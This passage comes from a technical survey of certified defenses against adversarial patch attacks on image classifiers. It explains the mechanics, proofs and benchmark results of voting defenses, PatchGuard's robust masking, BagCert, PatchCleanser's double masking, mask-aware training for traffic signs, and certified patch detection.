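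| Voting defense | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | ResNet-50 | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| Same method, trained by Salman and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| Smoothed ViT | ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViP | ViT-B, masked pretraining | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| ViP, larger network | ViT-L, masked pretraining | 74.1% | 45.4% |
| CrossCert's voting defense | Vision transformer | 71.4% | 41.2% |
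| Tighter vote count | ViT-B | 70.3% | 41.0% |
| Tighter vote count with PatchGuard masking | ViT-B | 68.9% | 43.5% |

The highest certified accuracy among these voting methods dates from 2022 and comes from the largest network. Masking defenses remain ahead in both clean and certified accuracy. In *MRCert*'s comparison, the masking defense PatchCURE had 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy, 10 and 12 points higher than voting. On the ten classes of ImageNette, the gap in clean accuracy was only about three points, with 96.2% for voting and 99.4% for masking. A narrow strip is often enough to tell a few dissimilar classes apart, but many ImageNet classes differ only in small details.

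Voting still has uses that masking defenses like PatchCleanser do not cover. It can certify an image that may already contain a patch, as a later section explains. It can also certify that the correct class stays among the top k answers, which matters for a product search that displays several results. The masking proof requires every masked copy to get the same label, so it can only certify the top answer.

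The 2025 paper's system, CostCert, improves the top-k proof by counting the votes an attacker would need to raise several rival classes at once. In its example, 17 ablations give 9 votes to "panda", 4 to "dog" and 4 to "cat", and a patch can touch 3 of the ablations. If all 3 are votes for "panda", it keeps 6. The older proofs compare classes in pairs, so they allow "dog" and "cat" to rise to 7 each and cannot rule out "panda" dropping to third place. But both rises together would take 6 votes, and the attacker has only 3. CostCert calculates that drawing both rivals level with "panda" takes 2 + 2 = 4 votes, so "panda" must stay in the top two.

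On ImageNet with a 2% patch, CostCert certified that the correct class stays among the top five for 66.4% of images, compared with 62.2% for PatchGuard's proof on the same network. The gap grows with patch size. With 19-pixel strips, top-1 certificates become impossible at a patch width just under 96 pixels. At 96 pixels, PatchGuard's proof certified no images even for the top five or ten answers, while CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images, depending on the dataset and the number of answers.

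## How PatchGuard masks suspicious features

PatchGuard runs the network once per image and protects the step that combines the network's features into a prediction. Its design is based on a study of why patches work so well against ordinary networks. In the attack on ResNet-50 described earlier, Xiang and colleagues tried only five random positions per image for their 3% patches, yet the failure rate was 99.9% on ImageNet, 99.1% on ImageNette and 95.5% on CIFAR-10.

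ResNet-50 turns a 224 by 224 image into a 7 by 7 grid of features. It averages the 49 features, and a final linear layer computes the class scores from the average. Since both steps are linear, applying the final layer to each feature first and averaging afterwards gives the same prediction. This order also gives every grid position a local score for each class, and these scores show which parts of the grid a patch has changed.

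On ImageNet, the share of grid positions where a wrong class had the highest local score rose from 59.9% on clean images to 84.4% under attack. On ImageNette, it rose from 15.3% to 56.4%. A small patch can change so many positions because ResNet-50's receptive fields are larger than the image.

The size of the changes mattered too. ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly even though most of its local predictions are wrong, so more wrong positions alone would hardly explain a 99.9% failure rate. The patches also produced abnormally large local scores for the wrong class, and averaging gives those scores full weight. If the true class leads a rival by 10 points at 48 positions, the rival still wins overall if it leads by more than 480 at the remaining one.

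### A network that classifies small squares

PatchGuard uses BagNet to limit how many features a patch can affect. Brendel and Bethge (2019) designed this network in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* to make image classification easier to explain. It computes class scores for each small square of the image and averages them, regardless of the squares' positions.

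BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 by 3 convolutions replaced by 1 by 1 convolutions, which do not widen the receptive field. Brendel and Bethge kept enough of the larger convolutions to get receptive fields 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, and named the versions BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33. The correct class was among BagNet-17's top five predictions for 80.5% of ImageNet images, and among BagNet-33's for 87.6%.

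BagNet's local scores explain both its successes and its mistakes. It often recognised a tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it up for the camera. It confused printed T-shirts with book jackets because both have lettering. Brendel and Bethge note that a picture of five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photo of a bicycle.

The final score is a plain sum over squares, which is useful for a certificate because a patch can change only the terms whose squares it overlaps. By the earlier formula, (p + r − 1)/s rounded up, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most 6 by 6 of the features in BagNet-17's 26 by 26 grid. It covers 2% of the pixels but affects up to 5.3% of the features. A patch one pixel wider could affect up to 7 features in each direction.

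### Masking the strongest window

Small receptive fields alone certify nothing, because a single affected feature could still hold a score large enough to decide the average. PatchGuard replaces the average with a procedure called robust masking. It carries out these steps for each class:

1. Set every negative local score for the class to 0. The resulting values are the class's evidence.
2. Add up the evidence in each of the 441 possible 6 by 6 windows, and pick the window with the largest total.
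3. If that window holds more than a share T of the class's total evidence, remove it.
4. Add up the evidence that remains.

The prediction is the class with the largest remaining sum. Each class has its own window, so the masks for "cat" and "dog" can lie in different places. Xiang and colleagues set T to 0 by default, so the procedure removes the strongest window of every class from every image, whether or not there is a patch.

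Masking lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly. When Xiang and colleagues removed a 6 by 6 window from BagNet-17's scores on ImageNette, average accuracy over all window positions fell from 95.9% to 95.8%. Setting negative scores to 0 lowered accuracy to 95.5%. The complete defense had 95.0% clean accuracy and took 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.1 milliseconds for the network alone.

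### Why the attacker cannot push up a rival

Suppose a patch affects a window w. For any rival of the true class, let t be the rival's evidence outside w, which the attacker cannot change, and let e be the evidence the attacker creates inside w. If the mask removes evidence e′, the rival's final sum is t + e − e′. There are four possibilities.

- **The mask covers w exactly.** Then e′ = e, and the final sum is t.
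- **The mask covers a window that doesn't touch w.** The procedure picks the strongest window, so e′ is at least e, and the final sum is at most t.
- **The mask overlaps part of w.** Say it removes q₁ from outside w and q₂ from the overlap, and misses q₃ in the rest of w. Then e = q₂ + q₃ and e′ = q₁ + q₂. Because the masked window is at least as strong as w, q₁ is at least q₃. The final sum is t + q₃ − q₁, which is at most t.
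- **There is no mask, because no window holds more than a share T of the evidence.** The share of w, which is e/(t + e), is then at most T as well. It follows that e is at most tT/(1 − T), and the final sum is at most t/(1 − T).

The rival's final sum therefore never exceeds t/(1 − T), whatever the attacker puts in the patch. With T = 0 the limit is t, the rival's evidence from outside the patch's reach. A higher threshold avoids unnecessary masking but raises the limit. At T = 0.6 the limit is 2.5t, and Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNette fell from 86.7% to 38.7%, while clean accuracy rose only from 95.0% to 95.5%.

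The attacker can also reduce the true class's evidence, at worst to 0 everywhere in w. Without Step 1, large negative scores inside w could cancel evidence elsewhere. The procedure then masks the true class's strongest remaining window, as it does for every class, so the true class loses the evidence in at most two windows.

PatchGuard certifies the image if, for every one of the 441 positions of w, the true class's lowest possible sum is at least as high as every rival's highest possible sum. All these sums come from one run of the network on the clean image.

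For example, an image might have a row of ten features, with T = 0 and a patch that can affect any two neighbouring features. The true class has evidence of 3 at every feature, and its only rival has 1. On the clean image, masking leaves 24 for the true class and 8 for the rival, so the prediction is correct. Under the worst attack, the true class loses two features to the patch and two to the mask, which leaves 6 × 3 = 18. The rival has at most 8 × 1 = 8, so PatchGuard also certifies the image.

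Now let the true class have evidence of 2 per feature and the rival 1.6. The clean image is still classified correctly, by 16 to 12.8. The worst attack the test considers removes the true class's evidence at two features and leaves the rival's unchanged. The true class then has 6 × 2 = 12 and the rival has 8 × 1.6 = 12.8, so the test fails. The test does not check whether any real arrangement of pixels would have that effect on the network.

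In this example the true class needs a third more evidence per feature than its rival. With BagNet-17's 676 features and the same even spread, it would need only 6% more, because two windows are a much smaller part of the grid. Real images are less favourable because most of the evidence lies around the shapes of objects, as Brendel and Bethge's maps show, so two windows can hold a large part of it.

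The window has to match the largest patch that the defender expects. Overestimating the patch size lowers certified accuracy only slightly. With a window meant for 3% patches, PatchGuard certified 87.1% of ImageNette images against 1% patches, compared with 89.0% for a window of the right size. PatchGuard also works against patches that defeat the plain voting rule. It certified 50.7% of ImageNette images against a 96 by 96 patch, which can affect 196 of BagNet-17's 676 features.

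To defend against several patches at once, PatchGuard suggests masking a fixed number of individual features with the highest evidence instead of one window. The limit on evidence for rival classes stays the same, but the true class loses more evidence because its strongest features are rarely all adjacent.

### Clipping, voting and training

On ImageNet with a 2% patch, PatchGuard on BagNet-17 reached 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy. The closest earlier method, *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), reached 49.5% and 7.1%. It also starts from BagNet's local scores, but it limits their size instead of masking any of them. It replaces each local score u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which lies between −1 and 1. A score of 0 becomes −0.76, 20 becomes 0, and 60 becomes 0.96.

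As in the CIFAR-10 comparison, the true class must lead on the unaffected positions by more than 2 points per affected position, or more than 72 points for a 32-pixel patch. This requirement is the same for every image, even if the true class had hardly any evidence in the affected window.

PatchGuard's masking rule explains only part of its advantage over Clipped BagNet, and the rest comes from training. Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet as usual, then for 20 more passes through the data, masking the window with the most evidence for the true class each time. The certification test does the same to the true class, so the network learned to spread its evidence. Without the extra training, PatchGuard certified 13.3% of ImageNet images, and its clean accuracy was almost the same, at 54.4%. The masking rule thus accounts for about 6 points of the gain over Clipped BagNet, and training for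 almost 13.

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, went further and trained a network directly on its certificate. Their system, BagCert, uses a similar network with small receptive fields. Its last layer turns each positive local score into 1 and every other score into 0, so each position can vote for any number of classes. Brendel and Bethge had already found that reducing BagNet-33's scores to 0 and 1 in a similar way lowered its top-five accuracy by only 3 to 4 points at the best thresholds.

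In the worst case, every affected position votes for the rival and not for the true class, so each one lowers the lead by 1. With k affected positions, the certificate requires that

lead on the unaffected positions > k, for every patch position

This is the tighter count that the previous section described for strips. It certified 22.9% of ImageNet images, compared with 18.9% for the same network under Levine and Feizi's rule, which requires a total lead of more than 2k. A table of running totals gives the sum over any rectangle immediately, so checking every patch position adds almost no time. BagCert processed all 50,000 validation images in about seven minutes.

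Training a network that outputs 0 or 1 takes a trick, because a step function is flat almost everywhere and gives no gradient. Metzen and Yatsura used the step when computing scores and the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when adjusting the weights. Using the smooth curve throughout was unreliable, and four out of five training runs fell to chance level. The training objective is the smallest average lead over any rival, up to a cap M:

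loss = −min( smallest lead over a rival ÷ number of positions, M )

The cap stops training from enlarging leads that are already safe. On ImageNet, BagCert sets M to 0.25, the lead that the 2k rule requires when a patch can affect an eighth of all positions. A 2% patch affects at most 144 of BagCert's 3,136 positions, or 4.6%. BagCert also needed a penalty that favours a clear winner, because with 1,000 classes the network otherwise settled on nearly constant scores.

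Shifting and rescaling Clipped BagNet's scores to run from 0 to 1 reduces its required lead from 2k to k, which is BagCert's rule. BagCert's higher certified accuracy must therefore come from its network, scores and training. PatchGuard's rule is more lenient than either, because the true class can lose only the evidence in its strongest remaining window, which is at most k if no position can have evidence above 1. On the same scores between 0 and 1, masking would thus certify every image that BagCert's rule does. Metzen and Yatsura list masking as a possible extension of BagCert.

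PatchGuard does not use bounded scores with BagNet, because BagNet is trained to average unbounded ones. When Xiang and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities, certified accuracy on ImageNette fell from 86.7% to 77.9%. Probabilities worked better for networks that classify strips of the image, because those networks learn to classify each strip separately. Masking helped these networks only slightly. On ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 15.7% of images when used with them, compared with 14.0% for plain voting.

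BagCert also does better than column ablation when the patch isn't square. On CIFAR-10, BagCert reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5 by 5 patches. Metzen and Yatsura then tested both defenses on every rectangle of 24 pixels. BagCert certified at least 40% of images for each shape, while column ablation's certified accuracy fell to nearly 0% for patches 12 or 24 pixels wide. Metzen and Yatsura do not regard column ablation as a general defense, because an attacker has no reason to prefer squares. PatchGuard handles rectangles by computing the window's width and height separately, which requires knowing the patch's shape in advance.

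Certified accuracy probably understates how well these networks resist real patches. When Metzen and Yatsura attacked BagCert, the patches usually flipped the scores in the middle of the affected block but were less effective near its edge, where a receptive field overlaps the patch by only a few pixels. The proof assumes the patch succeeds at all of these positions.

### Why accuracy stayed near 55%

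Masking accounts for little of the gap in clean accuracy between PatchGuard and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. BagNet-17 without the defense labels 56.5% of the images correctly, and the defense lowers this by 1.9 points. The other 19.6 points of the gap come from BagNet-17, which evaluates each 17 by 17 pixel square without using its surroundings.

Larger receptive fields improve clean accuracy but let a patch affect more features. A 32-pixel patch affects 8 by 8 features with 33-pixel fields, compared with 6 by 6 with 17-pixel fields. On ImageNette, BagNet-33 had higher clean accuracy than BagNet-17 (96.3% against 95.0%) but slightly lower certified accuracy (86.0% against 86.7%). BagNet-9 had lower clean and certified accuracy than both.

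Many of PatchGuard's failures on ImageNet involve a single similar class. PatchGuard certified the correct class as the top answer for 26.0% of images, but among the top two for 43.8% and the top five for 52.9%. This is probably because ImageNet contains many similar classes, such as related dog breeds, which share fur and other textures that fit into a small square.

The ceiling was partly due to training. For the later defense *PATCHCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained BagNet-17 from scratch with a newer recipe, which raised its undefended accuracy to 67.3%. The recipe also improved ResNet-50, to 80.1%, so the network with small receptive fields was still about 13 points less accurate. They then protected BagNet-17 with a different masking procedure, taken from PatchCleanser, and reached 65.4% clean and 44.1% certified accuracy. The table gives their figures for a 2% patch on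 ImageNet, except for the version without mask training.

| Defense | How it combines local scores | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | Limits each score, then adds | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| PatchGuard without mask training | Masks the strongest window | 54.4% | 13.3% |
| BagCert | Adds votes of 0 or 1 | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| PatchGuard | Masks the strongest window | 54.6% | 26.0% |
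| PatchCURE on BagNet-17 | PatchCleanser's masking | 65.4% | 44.1% |

Widening the receptive fields to 45 pixels raised PatchCURE's clean accuracy to 72.4% but lowered its certified accuracy to 34.9%. Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer whose attention covers only part of the image gave 78.3% clean and 44.2% certified accuracy. PatchCleanser, which hides parts of the image and so can use a network with unrestricted receptive fields, reached 82.5% and 61.1%. On the same graphics card, it classified 2.1 images per second, compared with 177 for PatchGuard.

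## How PatchCleanser masks the image twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) moved the masking from the network's features to the image's pixels. It blanks out a square of the image and runs an ordinary classifier on the rest. If the square hides the whole patch, none of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier, so the size of the network's receptive fields no longer matters.

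The defender does not know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser makes many copies of the image, each with a different square masked. With enough squares, at least one covers the patch wherever it is. The classifier usually labels that copy correctly, because most objects remain recognisable with a square missing. But the other copies still show some or all of the patch, and a patch designed against the defense could make the classifier give all of them the same wrong label. A majority vote would then return the attacker's label. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masking to find out which label comes from a clean copy.

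### A set of masks that hides every patch

In a covering mask set, at least one mask fully hides any patch that the threat model allows. Xiang and colleagues build such a set by sliding a square across the image in equal steps. Along one axis, let the image be n pixels long, the patch p pixels and the mask m pixels, and let the masks start s pixels apart. A mask that starts at pixel a hides the whole patch if the patch starts anywhere from a to a + m − p. The next mask takes over at a + s, so there is no gap if a + m − p is at least a + s − 1. The smallest safe mask size is therefore

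m = p + s − 1

A mask of this size hides the patch for exactly s starting positions. The patch has n − p + 1 possible starting positions, so k masks per axis are enough if

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per axis, the stride s is (224 − 32 + 1) / 6 ≈ 32.2, rounded up to 33, and the mask size is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back from 165 to stay inside the image. Using the same positions vertically gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels.

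Only the mask that starts at column 66 and row 0 completely hides a patch whose top left corner is at column 70 and row 10. About 95% of patch positions are likewise hidden by just one mask, since masks overlap enough to hide the same patch only when its starting row or column is between 160 and 164. A patch can therefore remain at least partly visible in 35 of the 36 masked copies, and in the worst case the true label would lose a vote by 35 to 1.

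Each mask covers 8% of the image, about four times the area of the patch. Masks no larger than the patch would have to move one pixel at a time, which would require 37,249 masks. Two masks per axis would give only four masks, but each would be 128 pixels wide and hide a third of the image. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 44.3% with four masks and 62.2% with 36. The gains became small as the number of masks approached 36.

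### Two rounds and three exits

The algorithm, called double masking, has three points at which it can return a label:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most frequent label, and go through the copies that received a different one. Add each of the 36 masks in turn to such a copy and classify the results. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
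3. If no dissenting copy passes this test, return the most frequent label from the first round.

The second masks include the one already on the copy, and applying it again changes nothing. Therefore, if the predictions in step 2 all agree, they agree on the copy's first-round label.

Suppose the image shows a dog and the attacker's patch is meant to produce the label "cat". In the first round, the classifier might label 33 copies "cat", two "fox" and one "dog". In the "fox" copies, at least part of the patch is still visible. One of the 36 second masks hides it, and the classifier labels that version "dog". The labels now differ, so the algorithm discards "fox". In the "dog" copy, the first mask already hides the patch, so the second masks only cover more of an unattacked picture. If the classifier labels all 36 versions "dog", the algorithm returns that label.

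For a clean image, the algorithm usually stops after the first round of masking, which takes 36 runs of the network. Each copy it tests whose label differs from the majority requires up to 35 more runs. Xiang and colleagues also describe challenger masking, a variant that needs less computation because it compares differently labelled copies in pairs. It provides the same certificates with slightly lower clean accuracy.

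### Why no exit can return a wrong label

The theorem behind PatchCleanser requires a property that Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. The network F must give the clean image x its true label y under every pair of masks from the covering set M:

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all m₀, m₁ ∈ M

The two masks may be the same, in which case the image has only one. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 pairs that repeat the same mask, or 666 masked images to check.

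Let x′ be any patched version of x, and let m\* be a mask that hides the whole patch. Since x and x′ differ only inside the patch, they are identical under m\*, with or without a second mask. Two-mask correctness then guarantees that every copy of x′ whose masks include m\* receives the label y, which rules out a wrong answer at each exit.

If all 36 first-round labels agree, they are all y, because one of them belongs to the copy under m\*, which has the label y.

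If a dissenting copy passes the second round, its 36 twice-masked versions all have the same label. One of those versions uses m\* as its second mask and has the label y, so the algorithm returns y. An attacker may be able to create a dissenting copy with a wrong label, but that copy fails the second round because adding m\* gives the label y.

The algorithm falls back on the majority label only if every copy with a different label fails the second round of masking. If the majority label were not y, the copy under m\*, which has the label y, would be one of those copies. All its twice-masked versions also have the label y, so it would have passed, and the algorithm would have stopped there. The majority label must therefore be y.

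Since the theorem covers every patched version of x, the certification program does not need to simulate an attack. It classifies the 666 masked versions of the clean image and compares each label with the true one. The 50,000 ImageNet validation images still require about 33 million runs of the network, which take 38 to 40 hours according to *MRCert*.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose masks a and b together hide so much that the network mislabels the clean image, while all other pairs give the right label. An attacker could place a patch that only mask a hides. In the first round, the copy masked by a receives the true label, but in the second round, adding b produces a wrong one. The algorithm discards the copy and may return the majority label, which the attacker may control. But the attacker still has to find pixels that make a wrong label the majority, and such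 pixels may not exist, so an image that fails certification is not necessarily vulnerable.

The test also needs the true label and an image without a patch, so it measures a classifier's robustness on a test set and cannot certify an image that may already contain a patch.

### The same defense around three networks

The theorem depends only on the labels that a network gives to masked images, so it applies to any classifier. Xiang and colleagues tested three networks that combine information across the image in different ways. ViT-B is a transformer, ResNetV2-50 is a convolutional network, and ResMLP-S24 uses linear layers to mix information between small squares of the image. The table gives their ImageNet results for a 2% patch and 36 masks.

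| Network | Accuracy without defense | Clean accuracy with PatchCleanser | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ResMLP-S24 | 80.2% | 79.4% | 53.8% |
| ResNetV2-50 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 53.0% |

With ViT-B, PatchCleanser certified more images than PatchGuard classified correctly without any attack (54.6%). Xiang and colleagues report that the conference's reviewers reproduced the results from the released code. The 82.5% clean and 61.1% certified accuracy quoted earlier for PatchCleanser come from the later PATCHCURE paper, where Xiang and colleagues explain that PatchCleanser's original figures are slightly higher because of extra pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs. *CertMask*, covered in a later section, has since reported 75.5% certified accuracy for a vision transformer with a single round of masking.

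The defense lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point for all three networks because double masking rarely replaces a correct majority label on a clean image. It does so only if a masked copy with a wrong label keeps that label under all 36 second masks.

Certified accuracy is much lower than clean accuracy because one wrong label among the 666 voids the certificate. To see how much of this gap an attacker could exploit, Xiang and colleagues optimized patches against the undefended ViT-B on 1,000 ImageNet images. With one random patch location and 100 optimization steps, accuracy fell to 1.7% without the defense and 77.2% with it. With ten locations and 200 steps, it fell to 0% and 69.9%. The certified accuracy on these images was 63.6%. The patches targeted the network without its defense, so an attack on the whole system might lower accuracy further.

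### What the network must recognise with parts missing

PatchCleanser works with a network of any structure, but the network must tolerate occlusion. For a 32-pixel patch, it must label the image correctly with any two 64 by 64 squares blank, which together can hide 16% of the picture. ViT-B's clean accuracy is only 2.3 points higher than ResNetV2-50's, but its certified accuracy is 9.1 points higher. Xiang and colleagues attribute ViT-B's lead to transformers being more robust to missing pixels.

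Training can improve this tolerance. Xiang and colleagues used Cutout, which blanks out parts of the training images, here two 128 by 128 pixel squares at random positions. They compared networks trained with and without Cutout on several datasets, including SVHN, where the task is to name the central digit in small photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN figures are for a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels.

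| Dataset and network | Clean, without Cutout | Certified, without Cutout | Clean, with Cutout | Certified, with Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 83.6% | 59.4% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNetV2-50 | 81.1% | 41.6% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetV2-50 | 94.3% | 39.4% | 97.8% | 78.8% |
| SVHN, ViT-B | 96.3% | 18.4% | 97.8% | 71.7% |
| SVHN, ResNetV2-50 | 96.6% | 0.9% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

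Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to certified accuracy. On SVHN, the ResNet trained without Cutout classified 96.6% of clean images correctly, but PatchCleanser certified almost none, probably because a mask can easily hide the strokes that distinguish digits. The digits fill little of the picture, and ordinary training doesn't require a network to identify them from fragments.

Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet generally rises with object size, since masks can hide small objects entirely. It also varies widely between classes, from 100% for hamsters and African hunting dogs to 4% for "screen" and the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed. ImageNet has classes similar to these last two, such as "monitor" and several other Swiss mountain dogs, so they may be hard to classify even without masks.

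Larger patches need larger masks. If the number of masks stays at 36, a 64 by 64 patch requires masks 90 pixels wide, and certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1%. A 112 by 112 patch, half as wide as the image, requires masks 130 pixels wide. PatchCleanser still certifies 20.5% of images against it and keeps clean accuracy above 80%. Masks made for a large patch also cover smaller ones, so a defender who is unsure of the patch's size can plan for a larger one and accept lower certified accuracy.

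Random Cutout squares often miss the parts of the image that the network depends on most. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains on the worst masks for each image, meaning those that produce the highest classification loss. Testing all 666 pairs of masks would take 666 runs of the network for every training image. The paper's method, Greedy Cutout, finds the worst single mask, keeps it in place, and then finds the worst second mask. This takes 36 + 35 = 71 runs, and a faster version takes 26.

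Greedy Cutout raised the certified accuracy of a ViT-B on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3% for a 3% patch and from 61.2% to 63.1% for a 2% patch, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. The small gain for the 2% patch suggests that ordinary Cutout had already given this network most of the benefit of such training. Training cannot fix some of the remaining failures, such as the images Saha and colleagues show in which the masks hide the whole object.

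### Traffic signs

Masks do the most harm when one small part of the image determines the class, as the symbol in the centre does on traffic signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* applies PatchCleanser to 2,000 test images from a German collection with 43 classes of sign. For a ResNet-50 working on 128 by 128 images, a patch covering 2.4% of the image is 20 by 20 pixels, and the formulas give a stride of 19 and masks of 38 by 38 pixels. For a five-layer convolutional network on 32 by 32 images, the patch is 5 by 5 and the masks are 9 by 9.

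The researchers measured the error of the five-layer network under each of the 36 masks separately. With normal training, masks at the image border caused errors on about 3% of signs. The four masks over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test set received a certificate.

Speed-limit signs such as 30, 50 and 80 differ only in the first digit. A mask that hides this digit makes all three look nearly the same, so the network can hardly tell them apart and must be wrong on most of them. Each mask appears in 36 of the 666 pairs, once by itself and 35 times with another mask. A single wrong label among these 36 makes the proof fail, even if the rest of the sign is clear and the other 35 masks do no harm.

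The failure is partly a real weakness. If an attacker puts a patch on the deciding digit, the mask that covers the patch may cover the digit too. The model then mislabels the one copy without any of the attacker's pixels, and there may be no correct label for the second round to confirm. But a 38 by 38 mask also has 3.6 times the area of a 20 by 20 patch, so a sign can fail the test even when enough of the digit would remain visible around the patch to read it.

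Hidden symbols probably also explain why the defense reduced clean accuracy more here than on ImageNet. The normally trained ResNet-50 classified 99.2% of clean signs correctly without the defense and 96.1% with it. When a mask covers the symbol on a clean sign, the model can give that masked copy a wrong label that differs from the majority. Adding a second mask elsewhere on the sign may not change that label, so it can pass the second round and replace the correct majority label. Under an actual patch attack, the same model's accuracy was slightly lower with PatchCleanser (74.6%) than without it (76.6%).

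The remedy in the study, mask-aware training, uses pairs of masks from the defense's own covering set. The training objective is to minimise

the average of loss( F(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ), y ) over training images and mask pairs (i, j)

The program draws mask j at random from all 36. Half of the time it draws mask i from the 16 inner masks, and otherwise from all 36, so it hides the centre of the sign more often than the border. Every training image has masks. Only the network's weights change, so the double-masking algorithm and its theorem still apply.

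| Network | Training | Clean, no defense | Clean, PatchCleanser | Certified | Under patch attack, PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | Normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Five-layer network | Mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The retrained networks must be using parts of the sign that normal training lets a network ignore, such as the visible edge of a half-hidden digit. Training cannot help when a pair of masks hides the whole symbol, which may account for some of the 40% of signs that the ResNet-50 still could not certify.

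The comparison probably overstates the advantage over PatchCleanser as Xiang and colleagues used it, because they train with Cutout by default, whereas the normally trained networks saw no masks in training. On house numbers, Cutout alone raised the certified accuracy of a ResNet from 0.9% to 65.3%, so it would probably have produced part of the gain on traffic signs too. The study does not test Cutout, or separate the effect of adding masks over the centre from the effect of using the defense's own mask set. Each network was also trained only once. With 2,000 test images, the sampling error is about one percentage point, which is too small to explain a gain of 55 points.

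## Detecting a patch, and certifying the image actually received

PatchCleanser guarantees the correct label whatever the patch contains, but only for images that pass a test, and about 38% of ImageNet images fail it even with PatchCleanser's best network. Certified detection gives a weaker guarantee, that the system issues a warning if a patch causes a wrong answer. Masking can prove this with one mask per copy of the image instead of two, and three or four masks prove more than PatchCleanser does. Each condition in the table requires every masked copy of a clean image to receive the true label. The masks come from a covering mask set and may repeat, so each condition includes those above it.

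| Masks per copy | What agreement proves |
|---|---|
| 1 | A patch that causes a wrong label triggers a warning |
| 2 | PatchCleanser returns the true label despite any patch |
| 3 | MRCert, a 2026 system, also certifies the clean image when it arrives without a known label |
| 4 | MRCert certifies every patched version of the image as well |

Each extra mask hides more of the picture, so fewer images meet the stronger conditions.

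### One mask per copy

A one-mask detector classifies the image it receives, then classifies each copy of the image with one mask applied. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it issues a warning.

Suppose x is a clean image whose one-mask copies all have the true label y, and an attacker submits a patched version x′ that the network F labels y′, a wrong class. Some mask m\* hides the whole patch. Since x and x′ differ only under that mask,

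F(x′ ⊙ m\*) = F(x ⊙ m\*) = y ≠ y′ = F(x′)

At least one copy has a different label from the received image, and one is enough to trigger a warning, even if the attacker controls every other copy.

The idea comes from *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020). Its masks are two pixels wider than the patch and move one pixel at a time, so there is always a 3 by 3 block of neighbouring masked copies that all hide the patch. A block votes for a class only if the classifier's average confidence in that class across the block, leaving out the lowest score, is high enough. The system warns if blocks vote for different classes. Because each vote depends on several copies, one stray error on a clean image seldom triggers an alarm.

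Sliding the mask pixel by pixel takes 676 network runs for a CIFAR-10 image and would take 36,481 for a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet. Xiang and colleagues avoided this in PatchGuard++ by masking the feature grid of BagNet-33 instead of the pixels. The network runs once, and only the final step, which takes little computation, repeats for each mask. Against 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, PatchGuard++ reached 78.0% clean and 76.3% certified accuracy with about a hundredth of the computation of Minority Reports, which reached 78.8% and 77.6%.

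### What a warning costs

A warning is useful only if something else can take over. Huang, Ma and Li (2021), in *PatchCensor*, give the example of a driving assistant that hands control to the driver or makes a cautious manoeuvre. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working can use a patch to force Minority Reports to abstain every time. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* also criticises certified detection for often resorting to fallback strategies.

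Minority Reports can also raise false alarms on clean images. Its confidence threshold controls how readily a block votes. With a high threshold, few blocks vote and false alarms are rare, but blocks that abstain cannot help detect a patch. On CIFAR-10, lowering the threshold reduced clean accuracy, which counts false alarms as errors, from 92.4% to 78.8% and raised certified accuracy from 43.8% to 77.6%.

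Some of detection's apparent advantage over recovery comes from tolerating false alarms. Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports and PatchCleanser with the same masks on ImageNet. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. But when both systems had about 84% clean accuracy, both certified about 60%, and PatchCleanser did so without raising any alarms.

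CrossCert, by Zhou and colleagues, protects some images against forced warnings. Its "unwavering" certificate guarantees the right label and no warning under any allowed patch. CrossCert uses a version of PatchCleanser that gives no warning when the masked copies determine the label and warns when it would otherwise fall back on the majority label. On ImageNet, up to 44.7% of images received this certificate.

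### Wrong labels and changed labels

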